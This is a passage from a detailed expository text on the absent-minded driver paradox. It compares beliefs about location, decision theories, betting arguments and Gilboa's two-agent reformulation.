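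Schwarz further objects, mistakenly, that no plan meets the conditions for action-optimality if the first exit also leads to a motel worth 1. In that case the planning payoff is 1 + 3p − 3p², which is highest at p = 1/2, and a driver who expects to use 1/2 at the other intersection is again indifferent at this one. When the driver can choose any p from 0 to 1, some p must be planning-optimal, and by Proposition 3 it is action-optimal too.

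### Bad plans that pass the test

An action-optimal plan need not be planning-optimal. Suppose that leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. In the bar, the driver's expected payoff is

(1 − p) + 2p² = 1 − p + 2p²,

and his best plan is obviously to continue at both exits, for a payoff of 2. On the road, it is

[1 + r(4q − 1)]/(1 + q).

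If he expects to continue at the other intersection (q = 1), he should continue at this one. If he expects to exit there (q = 0), he must be at the first intersection. If he drove on, he would take the second exit and get 0, so he should exit now and get 1. At q = 1/4 he is indifferent. The plans p = 0, p = 1/4 and p = 1 are therefore all action-optimal, though their expected payoffs, as calculated in the bar, are 1, 0.875 and 2.

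The plan p = 1/4 is the worst he could make. It passes because the test checks only the slope of the planning payoff, which is zero at the curve's lowest point as well as at its highest. *Imperfect-Recall Games* notes that, in general, the payoff from changing only the present action is a first-order approximation, a straight line that touches the planning curve at the current plan and can be badly wrong further away. If the driver here suspects that he continues slightly more often than one time in four, he should continue for certain, which takes him further from 1/4, whereas in the original problem a driver who suspects that his p is slightly above 2/3 should exit, which pushes it back down.

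Someone who forgets less than the driver can also be stuck with an inferior strategy if she can change only one choice at a time. Suppose the penalty taker who forgets her first choice is more likely to score on the right than on the left. She should choose right both times. But if she expects to choose left just before she kicks, her best choice before the whistle is also left, since a mismatch ruins the shot. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example of this form.

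Aumann, Hart and Perry's own example has three exits, worth 7, 0 and 22, and a payoff of 2 for driving past them all. The planning payoff is 7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³, and the best plan is to leave at the first exit for 7. The action-optimal plans are p = 0, p = 7/30 and p = 1/2. The plan p = 1/2 is worth only 6.5 in the bar, but a driver who follows it values his position on the road at 50/7, or about 7.14, which is more than the best plan's payoff of 7.

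A driver who had planned to leave at the first exit cannot get 7.14 by switching to p = 1/2 everywhere, because he controls only his present turn. If he drove on now, he would turn off at the second exit and get nothing. Even if he had followed p = 1/2 from the start, he would not average 7.14 per trip. That figure is an average over visits, so a trip that reaches the third exit, where the 22 is, counts three times, while a trip that ends at the first counts once. To choose among plans that pass the test, he has to compare their expected payoffs as calculated in the bar.

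Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that the driver has to coordinate his actions at the different intersections and that, because he is absent-minded, he can do so only at the planning stage. He should carry out the plan he chose then, whether it was the best one or, by mistake, one of the other action-optimal plans. If he chose no plan, he has to think hard on the road about what to do.

This answer works for the story as told, since the man in the bar has time to plan. It is less convincing for a driver who made a mistake or never planned. Under this answer, a driver who mistakenly planned to exit when the payoffs are 1, 0 and 2 must settle for 1, even though he can see at the intersection that continuing at both would have given him 2. Dai asks why he should not work out the best plan again at each intersection and follow it. The three premises allow this. If he reasons the same way at both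 intersections, and does so by recomputing the best plan, he can expect to continue at the other one, so continuing here is the best response.

Accepting plans that cannot be improved one turn at a time has an advantage once other people are involved. Lambert and colleagues describe an absent-minded driver who is fleeing from a policeman. He waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond the second, and a camera at the second exit ensures that he catches her if she leaves there. She escapes if she leaves at the first exit while he waits on the highway, or drives past both exits while he waits at the first. If he waits at the first exit with probability w, she escapes with probability

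p²w + (1 − p)(1 − w).

This curve bends upwards, so her best plan is always p = 0 or p = 1. The policeman can catch her every time if he knows which of these she has chosen, and she can evade him if she knows where he is. The game therefore has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies, meaning that for any pair of these strategies, at least one player would want to switch.

Lambert and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if each player is tested only on single turns, as Aumann, Hart and Perry test the driver. *Imperfect-Recall Games* contains the same result under the name "CDT equilibrium", after causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it brings about. At the equilibrium in the policeman game, the driver continues with probability 0.618, the policeman waits at the first exit with probability 0.447, and she escapes 38% of the time. Against this policeman, no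 other probability of continuing gives her a lower chance of escape. She would escape 55% of the time if she always took the first exit.

### Whether a change of action is a single event

Piccione and Rubinstein object to the first premise. Aumann, Hart and Perry had dismissed control over a later intersection as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask what mysterious process would convince the driver that changing his action now is a single event, which tells him nothing about what he will do in identical circumstances at the next intersection.

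The objection relies on a premise that Aumann, Hart and Perry accept, that the driver reasons the same way at both intersections. When he compares exiting now with continuing now while holding q at 2/3, he is considering combinations of actions that he knows his reasoning will never produce. But game theorists normally check an equilibrium this way. They ask whether a person would gain by departing from it alone, without supposing that anyone will. r must equal q in the driver's final answer, but not necessarily in every alternative he considers before reaching it.

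If the driver does treat a change now as evidence about the other intersection, the argument does not lead to Piccione and Rubinstein's p = 4/9 either. Had he been at an earlier intersection, he would have had the same reasons to change there, so the evidence extends to his past as well as his future. His belief about where he is must then vary with p, and his expected payoff on the road becomes

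(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

Schwarz calculates that this is highest at p ≈ 0.53, where it is about 1.67. Evaluated from the bar, that plan is worth 1.28, compared with 4/3 for p = 2/3. The formula again averages over visits, so maximising it does not maximise the driver's payoff from the trip.

The driver arrives at 4/9 only if he supposes that a change of plan carries forward to the next intersection but not back to the previous one. He could suppose this if he remembered the new plan. But if he also remembered planning 2/3 in the bar, and now found 1/3 in its place, he could infer that he had already passed an intersection, which by assumption he cannot tell. Unless he forgets the original plan when he replaces it, it seems more natural to assume that such a forgetful driver controls only his present turn.

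However, it is still an assumption that the driver controls only his present turn, and nothing in the tree represents it. Lambert and colleagues find the approach appealing and place it at one extreme of a range, with full control over later actions at the other. They consider it especially apt for Isbell's organisation, whose agents share a goal but cannot coordinate, and less apt for a person with more control over his later actions.

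Aumann, Hart and Perry also complained that Piccione and Rubinstein had never produced an explicit scenario in which the paradox occurs. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that it would be quite a feat to produce the barber of the well-known paradox, who shaves all those, and only those, who do not shave themselves. They added that a scenario cannot, by definition, contain a paradox if it has to rest on assumptions that guarantee consistent behaviour.

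The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz later reached a verdict close to Aumann, Hart and Perry's by a somewhat different analysis. Piccione and Rubinstein held that reaching an intersection brings the driver no news. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, Rabinowicz (2003) holds that it does inform him that his circumstances have changed, even though he expected the change all along, and that he re-evaluates his strategy as a result. With the usual payoffs and p = 2/3, the strategy's worth rises from 4/3 in the bar to 8/5 on the road. Rabinowicz thinks this rise only appears to give the driver a reason to go back on his plan. The figures support this for a driver who controls one turn, because every alternative open to him at the intersection rises in value by the same amount as the plan.

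## How likely it is that this is the first intersection

The driver needs a value for α, the probability that he is at the first intersection, whatever he thinks he controls. Aumann, Hart and Perry's argument for keeping to p = 2/3 works only with the frequency belief, α = 1/(1 + p). Piccione and Rubinstein also used that belief, but they had no firm view on whether it was right, and they found the Z-consistent belief, α = 1 − p/2, reasonable too. The two beliefs differ by at most 0.09 for any given p, but they can lead to different driving choices and different bets.

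### Counting visits or counting trips

If the driver tosses a fair coin at each intersection, then p = 1/2 and the frequency belief is α = 2/3. This belief matches the long-run share of visits that are to the first intersection.

The Z-consistent belief gives each complete trip the probability it had in the bar and divides that probability equally among the trip's visits to intersections. The trip that ends at the first exit has probability 1/2 and includes one visit, so all of that 1/2 goes to the first intersection. The trips home and to the motel have a combined probability of 1/2 and include two visits each, so 1/4 goes to each intersection. Therefore α = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. For any p, α = (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2.

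Philosophers know this disagreement from the Sleeping Beauty problem, an early version of which appeared in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper. Experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, making her forget the first waking before the second. *Thirders* hold that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/3, since in the long run a third of her wakings follow heads. *Halfers* hold that she should give it 1/2, since she always knew that she would wake.

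The driver with a fair coin is in Sleeping Beauty's position if turning off at the first exit counts as heads and each visit to an intersection counts as a waking. The probability that this trip is one where he turns off at the first exit is 1/3 on the frequency belief and 1/2 on the Z-consistent belief.

Both answers have an odd consequence. Suppose the driver sees a sign showing that he is at the first intersection. Under the Z-consistent belief, he had assigned probability 1/2 to being there and about to exit, and 1/4 to being there and about to continue. Ruling out the second intersection should therefore make him two-thirds sure that a fair coin he has not yet tossed will land on "exit". Under the frequency belief, he had assigned 1/3 to each of these cases, so after seeing the sign he considers the two outcomes equally likely. But without the sign, the frequency belief makes him two-thirds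 sure that the first toss of a fair coin on this trip lands on "continue", although he has seen only what he expected to see.

### Combining belief with control

The driver's best p depends on his belief and on what he takes himself to control.

| What the driver takes himself to control | Frequency belief | Z-consistent belief |
|---|---|---|
| The present turn only | 2/3 | 0.74 |
| Every visit, with α changing as p changes | 0.53 | 2/3 |
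| This visit and any later one, with α held fixed | 4/9 | 1/2 |

A driver who controls only his present turn expects to continue with some probability q at the other intersection. Continuing now is worth α(4 − 3q) + (1 − α), and exiting is worth 4(1 − α). The two are equal when α(4 − 3q) = 3(1 − α). With the frequency belief, this gives the action-optimal q = 2/3. With the Z-consistent belief, the equation becomes 3q² − 13q + 8 = 0, so q = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.743. This value is higher because the Z-consistent belief gives a higher probability that he is at the first intersection, where he should continue.

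In the second row, any p the driver chooses also applies at an intersection he may already have passed. With the frequency belief, he expects a payoff of (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. With the Z-consistent belief, each trip keeps the probability it had in the bar, so his expected payoff is still 4p − 3p² and the best p is still 2/3.

The last row uses Piccione and Rubinstein's test of time consistency. Only p = 4/9 passes with the frequency belief, and only p = 1/2 passes with the Z-consistent belief. In the second case, p = 1/2 gives α = 3/4, and the best p from the current intersection on is then again 1/2.

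The driver's preferred p rises from 4/9 to 0.53 when α is allowed to vary with p. If he plans on 4/9, his position is worth 2.67 at the second intersection and only 1.19 at the first. When he considers a slightly higher p with α held fixed, the gains and losses at this intersection and the next cancel, so he leaves p alone. If he also assumes that he used the higher p at any earlier intersection, he must think it more likely that he is already at the second, where his position is worth more. A higher p therefore looks better to him until he reaches 0.53. This is odd, because nothing he decides now can change which intersection he has already reached.

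In the 2008 draft, Schwarz calls Piccione and Rubinstein's fixed α a mistake, but it follows from their definition, under which a new plan affects only what happens from that point on.

The Z-consistent column also depends on how the driver treats his coin. As the example of the sign showed, a driver who holds the Z-consistent belief and learns that he is at the first intersection should put the probability that he continues there at p/(2 − p) instead of the coin's bias, p. The 2/3 in the second row relies on this adjustment. If he combined α = 1 − p/2 with the coin's ordinary bias, he would choose about 0.58.

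The 0.74 in the first row depends on the ordinary bias. With Schwarz's adjustment, a driver who expects to use 0.743 at the other intersection values exiting for certain and continuing for certain at 1.49 each, but tossing the 0.743 coin at only 1.32. He should continue for certain if he expects a q below 0.743 and exit for certain if he expects one above 0.743, so no coin passes the test. In a blog post of the same year, *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz notes that on one interpretation the driver's decision remains unstable even when he may randomise.

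### Which decision theory goes with which belief

The first two rows of the table correspond to two theories of rational choice. The first row fits causal decision theory, because the driver's choice here does not cause his choice at the other intersection. The second fits *evidential decision theory*, which evaluates an act by what the person should expect if he learned that he performs it. A driver who continues here has good evidence that he continues at the other intersection too.

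Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, combined each of these theories with thirding and with halfing and found that all four combinations lead to different solutions. The table contains 2/3 twice, but as different kinds of solution. The driver in the top left cell is indifferent among all coins once he expects to use 2/3 at the other intersection. A driver with the Z-consistent belief and control over every visit strictly prefers the 2/3 coin to any other.

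The two theories also disagree about the driver without a coin, as Milano and Perea explain in summarising Schwarz's results. According to evidential decision theory, he should continue. If he exits, he would have exited at an earlier intersection too, so he must be at the first and will get 0, while continuing takes him to the motel. According to causal decision theory, his decision is unstable, because the more confident he is that he continues, the better exiting looks. He may end up undecided, at a level of confidence in continuing that makes both actions look equally good.

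That degree of confidence is either 2/3 or 4/5, depending on whether we assume that a driver who continues at both intersections is equally likely to be at either one. Without this assumption, 2/3 comes from the same equation as the 2/3 coin, with q now standing for the driver's uncertainty about his own choice. With it, a driver at an intersection who gives probability x to being someone who continues at both assigns x/2 to each place. Continuing is then worth 4(1 − x) + x and exiting is worth 4(x/2), and these are equal at x = 4/5.

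*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* pairs causal decision theory with the frequency belief and evidential decision theory with the Z-consistent belief, which it calls generalized double halving. These are the two cells that contain 2/3. Earlier work had shown how each belief can support good decisions when combined with a suitable decision theory. The paper builds on this work, which includes Briggs's *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010) and a 2022 working paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer.

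Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that a planning-optimal plan always passes the evidential test with Z-consistent beliefs, and that any plan that passes this test also passes the causal test with frequency beliefs. Neither converse holds. If the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and driving past both 2, then p = 0, p = 1/4 and p = 1 all pass the causal test, but only p = 1, the best plan, passes the evidential test. The evidential test rules out the other two because the driver has a single information set, so changing his choice there changes his whole plan. The forgetful penalty taker makes her two choices at different information sets, and a plan that has her choose the inferior side can still pass the evidential test.

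The driver in that paper gets 1 for reaching home and 0 otherwise, so his best plan is p = 1/2. Both recommended pairings also give 1/2. The frequency belief with control over every visit gives 0.41, and the Z-consistent belief with control over the present turn gives 0.59.

### Bets that go wrong

One way to test a belief is to see whether someone who bets on it can expect to lose money. Piccione and Rubinstein tried this on a problem much like Sleeping Beauty. Chance sends a person left or right with equal probability. He reaches a certain information set once on the left, and twice on the right if he continues the first time, as he plans to. At the information set, the probability that he is on the left is 1/2 under the Z-consistent belief and 1/3 under the frequency belief.

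Every time he gets there, someone offers him a bet that pays $1.10 if he is on the left and costs him $1 if he is on the right. With the Z-consistent belief he expects to gain 5 cents, so he accepts. But on the right he accepts twice, so he wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 half the time, for an average loss of 45 cents. With the frequency belief he expects to lose 30 cents on each bet, so he refuses. Piccione and Rubinstein call this "a sort of 'money pump'", though he comes out ahead half the time.

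The pump works only if the halfer evaluates each bet by itself. If he assumes that accepting now means accepting at every visit, he will count the loss on the right as $2, expect to lose 45 cents, and refuse.

A thirder who reasons about every visit at once can lose money too. Suppose the bet costs $3 on the left and pays $1 per visit on the right. If he counts both acceptances on the right, he expects (2/3)($2) − (1/3)($3), a gain of 33 cents, and accepts. But he will lose $3 half the time and win $2 half the time, for an average loss of 50 cents. Had he considered only the present bet, he would have expected to lose 33 cents and refused. The losses in these bets come from combining the Z-consistent belief with control over one turn, or the frequency belief with control over every visit, so they do not show that either belief is wrong in itself. The same combinations lead the driver away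 from 2/3.

### The forgetful passenger

Surprisingly, the frequency belief makes even a passenger with no control over the car change her prediction when she reaches an intersection. In an example from Aumann and colleagues, the car exits with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections, and the passenger cannot tell them apart or remember whether she has passed one. At the start, her probability that the car will drive past both exits is 1/4. At an intersection, she assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first, where the chance of passing both exits is still 1/4, and 1/3 to being at the second, where it is 1/2. Her overall probability that the car will pass both therefore rises to 1/3.

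Someone now offers her a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car drives past both exits. At the start, the ticket is worth $25 to her, so buying it would lose her $5 on average. At an intersection it is worth $33.33, so buying it would gain her $3.33 on average. She knew from the start that the car would reach an intersection and that she would want the ticket there, so it seems she might as well buy it straight away.

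This is because if she buys a ticket at one intersection, she buys one at every intersection the car reaches. Half the time the car leaves at the first exit and she loses $30. A quarter of the time it leaves at the second and she loses $60. A quarter of the time it passes both, and her two tickets, which cost $60, both win, for a profit of $140. On average she gains $5. A ticket bought at the first intersection loses $5 on average, the same as one bought at the start. A ticket bought at the second gains $20 on average, but she reaches that intersection only half the time. She would like to buy only at the second intersection, but she cannot recognise it.

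Aumann and colleagues use the same calculation to argue for the frequency belief. A passenger who buys at every intersection buys 1.5 tickets per trip on average and collects an average of $50 in prizes, so she breaks even at $33.33 per ticket. To regard that price as fair at an intersection, she must assign probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection and 1/3 to being at the second. The argument assumes that she considers each ticket separately. A halfer who does so would value one ticket at $25 and turn down the $30 offer, but if she took account of all the tickets she would buy by the same reasoning, she would expect to gain $5 per trip and would buy.

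The passenger can foresee her probability rising from 1/4 to 1/3, yet she doesn't adopt the higher figure at once. This seems to conflict with Bas van Fraassen's principle of reflection, which requires present beliefs to agree with the beliefs one expects to hold later. Milano and Perea, drawing on work by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, explain why the principle does not apply to the driver, and their reason also applies to the passenger. Reflection can fail when a person will not be able to tell that the later moment has come. The passenger is certain to reach only the first intersection, and she won't know that it is the first when she gets there. If she did know, her probability would still be 1/4.

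This effect can occur without absentmindedness. Aumann and colleagues give another example, in which no trip passes through the same information set twice, but the passenger forgets something along the way and her probability is certain to rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

### A trip worth 4/3 in the bar and 8/5 on the road

The driver's valuation of his trip rises in the same way. At p = 2/3 he expects a payoff of 4/3 in the bar and 8/5 at an intersection, even if he does not consider changing his plan. *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness* (Grove and Halpern, 1997) examines this discrepancy. As Piccione and Rubinstein report in their reply, Grove and Halpern imagine someone offering the driver 4/3 to give up the trip. He considers this a fair price in the bar but too low once he reaches an intersection, even though he knew he would reach one.

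Grove and Halpern compare two ways of assigning probabilities to pairs made up of a complete trip and an intersection on that trip. The driver has five such pairs. The first way splits each trip's probability equally among its intersections, which leads to the Z-consistent belief. The second gives every pair the full probability of its trip and then scales all five probabilities down to add up to 1, which leads to the frequency belief. For p = 2/3, the probabilities are as follows.

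| Trip | Intersection | Payoff | Trip's probability divided among its visits | Trip's probability given to every visit, then scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area | First | 0 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Home | First | 4 | 1/9 | 2/15 |
| Home | Second | 4 | 1/9 | 2/15 |
| Motel | First | 1 | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| Motel | Second | 1 | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| Expected payoff | | | 4/3 | 8/5 |

The higher figure is an average over visits to intersections. If 30 of 90 trips end in the disastrous area, 20 at home and 40 at the motel, the payoffs add up to 120, or 4/3 per trip. If the driver writes down each trip's eventual payoff once for every intersection he visits, he makes 150 entries that add up to 240, or 8/5 per entry. The disastrous trips make up a third of his trips but only a fifth of his entries, because each includes one intersection and the other trips include two.

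Grove and Halpern conclude that the expected value of a game to a player in the middle of it is not well defined when the player is absentminded. They therefore object to Piccione and Rubinstein's argument for time inconsistency, which depends on calculating that value.

The figure of 8/5 can mislead the driver. Suppose that at every intersection someone offers him 1.5 to stop. If he expects to refuse at the other intersection and considers only the present offer, he refuses now as well, since 1.5 is less than 1.6. He then averages 4/3 per trip, whereas if he had accepted every time, he would have stopped at the first intersection with 1.5. He is right that he would not gain by accepting this one offer while refusing the other, but 8/5 is not the value of the whole trip.

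In the 2008 draft, Schwarz took the gap between 4/3 and 8/5 as a reason to be a halfer, since the Z-consistent belief removes it. Baratgin and Walliser (2010), in *Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver*, reinterpreted the driver's problem and concluded that it supports the thirder's answer. The gap is weak evidence for either side, because an average over visits and an average over trips can both be correct, and they will usually differ when some trips include more visits than others.

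### States that depend on what the driver does

Leonard Savage's theory of choice, the standard justification for maximising expected payoff, separates states of the world from the acts a person can choose. A person may be unsure whether it will rain, but taking an umbrella does not affect the rain. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that "I am at the second intersection" is not a state of this kind, because whether the driver is there depends on what he did at the first intersection, and he does the same thing at both.

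Milano and Perea add that states should be mutually exclusive, but a driver who reaches the second intersection has also reached the first. They rewrite the problem in two ways, and the version that satisfies both of Savage's requirements changes the story. In it, the driver may or may not be absent-minded at each exit. If he is, he drives past without noticing it, even if he planned to leave there, and later has no memory of it. In the bar, he is unsure which exits he will miss, and his plan has no effect on that.

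| Plan | Misses neither exit | Misses only the first | Misses only the second | Misses both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Leaving is better than continuing if four times the probability of missing only the first exit, plus the probability of missing both, is more than 1. When he notices an exit, he rules out the possibility of missing both and scales up the other probabilities. He has no reason to change his mind, because both plans lead to the motel in the case he ruled out, so the same plan is still better. For example, if the four states are equally likely, leaving is worth 1.25 in the bar and 4/3 once he notices an exit, while continuing is worth 1 both times.

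If the driver in this version always tries to leave but misses each exit independently with probability m, his expected payoff is 4m(1 − m) + m², or 4m − 3m². This is the original payoff curve with m in place of p, so his lapses have the same effect as the coin did, and he does not need to toss one.

The drawback of this solution is that it removes the difficulty from the story. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver is alert at every exit, makes a decision there, and forgets it only afterwards, whereas Milano and Perea's driver makes no decision at an exit he misses. If he plans to leave, he takes the first exit he notices, so he never acts on that plan twice in one trip. Milano and Perea acknowledge that this is a reformulation and offer another model that keeps to the original story.

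This other model treats the time as uncertain, as in the second derivation of the frequency belief, and combines each of the three trips with an earlier and a later moment. The resulting six states are mutually exclusive. Seeing an intersection rules out the state in which the driver has already turned off, so Milano and Perea treat it as new information, contrary to Piccione and Rubinstein's assumption. The driver then chooses the p that maximises his expected payoff on the road, with the probabilities of all the states varying with p, which gives √(7/3) − 1. Milano and Perea admit that the states still depend on his act, so Savage's objection applies to this model too.

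They also consider having the driver move the probability of the state he ruled out to the earlier moment of the same trip, instead of spreading it over all the remaining states. This gives the Z-consistent belief, and p = 2/3. They reject it because it exposes the driver to a *Dutch strategy*, a set of bets made at different times that each look favourable when he accepts them but together lose him money however the trip ends.

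Their proof shows how to construct such bets. Suppose p = 2/3, so that in the bar the driver assigns probability 2/3 to ending up safe, at home or at the motel. With the Z-consistent belief, he still assigns it 2/3 on the road. In the bar, he accepts a bet that pays 2 if he ends up safe and costs 3.50 if he does not. At every intersection, he accepts a bet that costs 1.25 if he ends up safe and pays 3 if he does not. Each bet has an expected gain of 1/6 by his beliefs when he accepts it. If he ends up safe, he has accepted the road bet twice, so he wins 2 and loses 2.50, a net loss of 0.50. If he ends up in the disastrous area, he has accepted it once, so he loses 3.50 and wins 3, which is also a net loss of 0.50.

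With the frequency belief, he would assign a probability of 4/5 to ending up safe and refuse the road bet. Milano and Perea prove that he is immune to bets of this form exactly when the odds he gives to ending up safe are twice as high on the road as they were in the bar. The frequency belief doubles the odds because safe trips include two visits.

This theorem supports only the frequency belief, though Milano and Perea take it to support p = 0.53. A driver with that belief meets the theorem's condition whether he uses 2/3 or 0.53. The proof also has the driver evaluate each road bet by itself, because he has no immediate control over what he accepts at the other intersection. But 0.53 is the best choice only if he assumes that his present choice of p also applies at the other intersection. A driver who made the same assumption about the bets would count the cost of the road bet as 2.50 and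 refuse it, even if he held the Z-consistent belief.

Milano and Perea accept that the driver should choose differently at the two stages. They argue that a driver who has to fix p in the bar should choose 2/3, and one who is free to choose on the road should use 0.53. The freedom to choose on the road therefore lowers his average payoff per trip.

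## Two agents in random order: Gilboa's model

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, assigns the driver's two turns to two different players, so that the game tree itself gives each player control over only one turn.

### Why one self per information set is not enough

Strotz devised his series of selves for people whose tastes change. Gilboa cites later work in this tradition, including a paper he wrote with Ferreira and Maschler on games in which players' utilities change during play.

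The same method can be used for a person whose tastes stay the same. The modeller creates one self per information set, gives each the person's own payoffs, and looks for an equilibrium among them. A driver who can count exits has two information sets and therefore two selves. The second self turns off, because home is worth 4 and the motel only 1. The first self foresees this and drives on. The driver gets home, as he would if he followed a single complete plan.

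This agreement holds whenever a person has perfect recall and the modeller uses a suitably strict notion of equilibrium. Piccione and Rubinstein call it the "no single improvement" property. If a plan is not the best one, the person can raise the expected payoff by changing the action at just one information set. The modeller can therefore analyse the decisions one at a time or all at once and reach the same answer.

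This method gives the absent-minded driver a single self, which decides at both intersections. The textbook chapter *Modeling Limited Memory* concludes that absentmindedness calls for a different definition of the selves. To split the driver, the modeller has to create one player for each visit to an intersection.

Gilboa lets chance decide which player comes first, so that each player is as ignorant of his position as the driver is. If the order were fixed, each would know which intersection he was at. The first would continue, the second would exit, and they would collect 4 every time.

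### The tree

The tree begins with a fair coin toss. On heads, agent 1 reaches the first intersection and can exit, which ends the trip in the disastrous area (payoff 0), or continue. If he continues, agent 2 reaches the second intersection and either exits to home (4) or continues to the motel (1). On tails, the agents swap places. Both agents receive the trip's payoff, even if only one of them had a turn.

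Neither agent sees the coin. Agent 1's information set contains the first intersection after heads and the second intersection after tails, and agent 2's contains the other two. The two intersections in each set follow different coin results, so no path passes through both, and the tree contains no absentmindedness. Neither agent forgets an earlier action, because each acts at most once. Rapsch (2024), in *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II*, proves that a version of the model built from sets of outcomes has perfect recall.

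### The payoff and the equilibria

Let agent 1 continue with probability p₁ and agent 2 with probability p₂. After heads, they get home if agent 1 continues and agent 2 exits, and they reach the motel if both continue, so their expected payoff is 4p₁(1 − p₂) + p₁p₂, or 4p₁ − 3p₁p₂. After tails it is 4p₂ − 3p₁p₂. The average of the two is

2p₁ + 2p₂ − 3p₁p₂.

If both agents use the same p, this becomes 4p − 3p², the payoff that the driver calculated in the bar.

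Agent 1 takes p₂ as given. For him the payoff is a straight line in p₁ with slope 2 − 3p₂, so he should continue if p₂ is below 2/3, exit if it is above 2/3, and may do either if it is exactly 2/3. The same goes for agent 2. The game therefore has three equilibria:

| p₁ | p₂ | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the first equilibrium, both agents behave as the planning-optimal driver does. In the other two, one agent always continues and the other always exits. They get home if the agent who continues comes first and end up in the disastrous area if he comes second, so their average payoff is 2.

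At p₁ = p₂ = 2/3, neither agent can gain by changing his probability alone, but both gain if they change their probabilities in opposite directions. Raising p₁ by t and lowering p₂ by t gives an expected payoff of 4/3 + 3t². If both move by t in the same direction, the payoff falls by 3t². The symmetric equilibrium therefore gives the highest payoff available when the agents must use the same probability, but the lowest among pairs of probabilities that average 2/3.

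### What an agent learns from getting a turn

The belief about location, which was problematic for the single driver, follows here from Bayes' rule. Each agent is equally likely to be first or second. The first agent always reaches an intersection, while the second reaches one only if the first continues, which happens with probability q. An agent at an intersection therefore assigns probability 1/(1 + q) to its being the first intersection, which is the frequency belief.

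Once he gets a turn, his expected payoff also matches the one that Aumann, Hart and Perry calculated for the driver on the road. Before the trip, an agent who continues with probability r expects 2q + r(2 − 3q). He gets a turn with probability (1 + q)/2, and if he doesn't, the trip has ended in the disastrous area with a payoff of 0. His expected payoff given that he gets a turn is therefore the first expression divided by the second, or [4q + r(4 − 6q)]/(1 + q), which is their formula. Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, describes the two arguments as essentially the same.

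Lipman also thinks that Gilboa's version clearly resolves the puzzle raised by Grove and Halpern, whose driver values his trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 8/5 at an intersection he was certain to reach. In Gilboa's game, neither agent is certain to reach an intersection. At the symmetric equilibrium, each has a 1/6 chance of never getting a turn, because the other agent may come first and exit, which pays 0. An agent who gets a turn can rule out this case, so his valuation should rise. The rise from 4/3 to 8/5 is the right size, since 5/6 of 8/5 is 4/3.

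The resolution works for each agent separately. The man in the bar still knows that one of the two agents will get the first turn and will then value the trip at 8/5. He can treat that as new information only if he thinks of himself as one particular agent, who might not have had a turn.

### Gilboa's case for rewriting the problem

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa goes beyond proposing this model and argues that decision problems "can and should" be written so that no information set contains more than one decision point on any path. He holds that this rule follows from classical decision theory, and that the paradox arises because the original tree violates some of the theory's basic assumptions, many of which usually go unstated.

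One such assumption is Savage's requirement that an agent's choice not affect the state of the world, which the single driver's location fails to meet. In Gilboa's game, an agent can be unsure of his place in the order and of the other agent's choice, but his own choice affects neither.

| His place | The other agent | Payoff if he exits | Payoff if he continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Exits | 0 | 4 |
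| First | Continues | 0 | 1 |
| Second | Exits | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Continues | 4 | 1 |

In the third row the agent never gets a turn, so his choice makes no difference. Getting a turn rules out that row but doesn't change how exiting compares with continuing. An agent who judged a choice best before the trip will therefore still judge it best at the intersection. Milano and Perea also found a version of the story that satisfies Savage, but their driver had to sleep through some of his exits. In Gilboa's model the driver is awake at both exits but is treated as two people.

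### What the split takes for granted

In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein object that treating the driver as separate agents eliminates "by definition" the possibility that he controls what he does at a later intersection, so the paradox disappears before the analysis starts. They also classify Gilboa's model as one without a planning stage, so there is no earlier plan, made at the bar, for the decision on the road to conflict with.

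The first part of this complaint is right, but the restriction is at least visible in Gilboa's tree. Anyone who thinks the driver can decide both turns at once can point to where a second player moves and object that it should be the same driver.

They also object that the game matches neither the physical situation nor how a sensible person would perceive it. They think nobody on a highway regards himself as two selves who are equally likely to act first, each taking the other's behaviour as given. They quote Gilboa as analysing the situation in terms that can only be "observed" by introspection.

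The coin toss corresponds to no event in the story, and the answer depends on the coin being fair. If agent 1 comes first with probability w, the expected payoff is 4wp₁ + 4(1 − w)p₂ − 3p₁p₂. With w = 0.6, the only equilibrium in which both agents randomise has p₁ = 0.53 and p₂ = 0.8. For any w other than 1/2, no equilibrium has the two agents behaving alike, because each can infer something about his position from which agent he is. With a fair coin, an agent learns nothing about his position from knowing which agent he is, just as the driver learns nothing about his position from knowing who he is.

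The tree exactly describes a highway where a fair coin toss decides which of the two exits has a red lantern and which has a green one. The driver is still forgetful, but he can see the colour. In the bar he can now plan to continue at red and exit at green. This plan has an expected payoff of 2 and doesn't require him to randomize. Seeing red or green corresponds to being agent 1 or agent 2.

This lantern highway also shows that the conflict can arise even when no path meets an information set twice. A driver who follows his plan sees the green lantern on every trip, half the time at the first exit and half the time at the second. When he sees it, exiting is worth 2, as he expected. But if he can revise the whole plan and remember the revision, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's test of time consistency, he would rather continue at green and exit at red. That is worth 4 if he is at the first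 exit and 1 if he is at the second, or 2.5 on average. He wants to change his plan even though he has learned nothing new and his preferences are the same. Gilboa's agents avoid this conflict because the agent at the green lantern has no control over the choice at the red one.

### Can symmetry rule out the payoff of 2?

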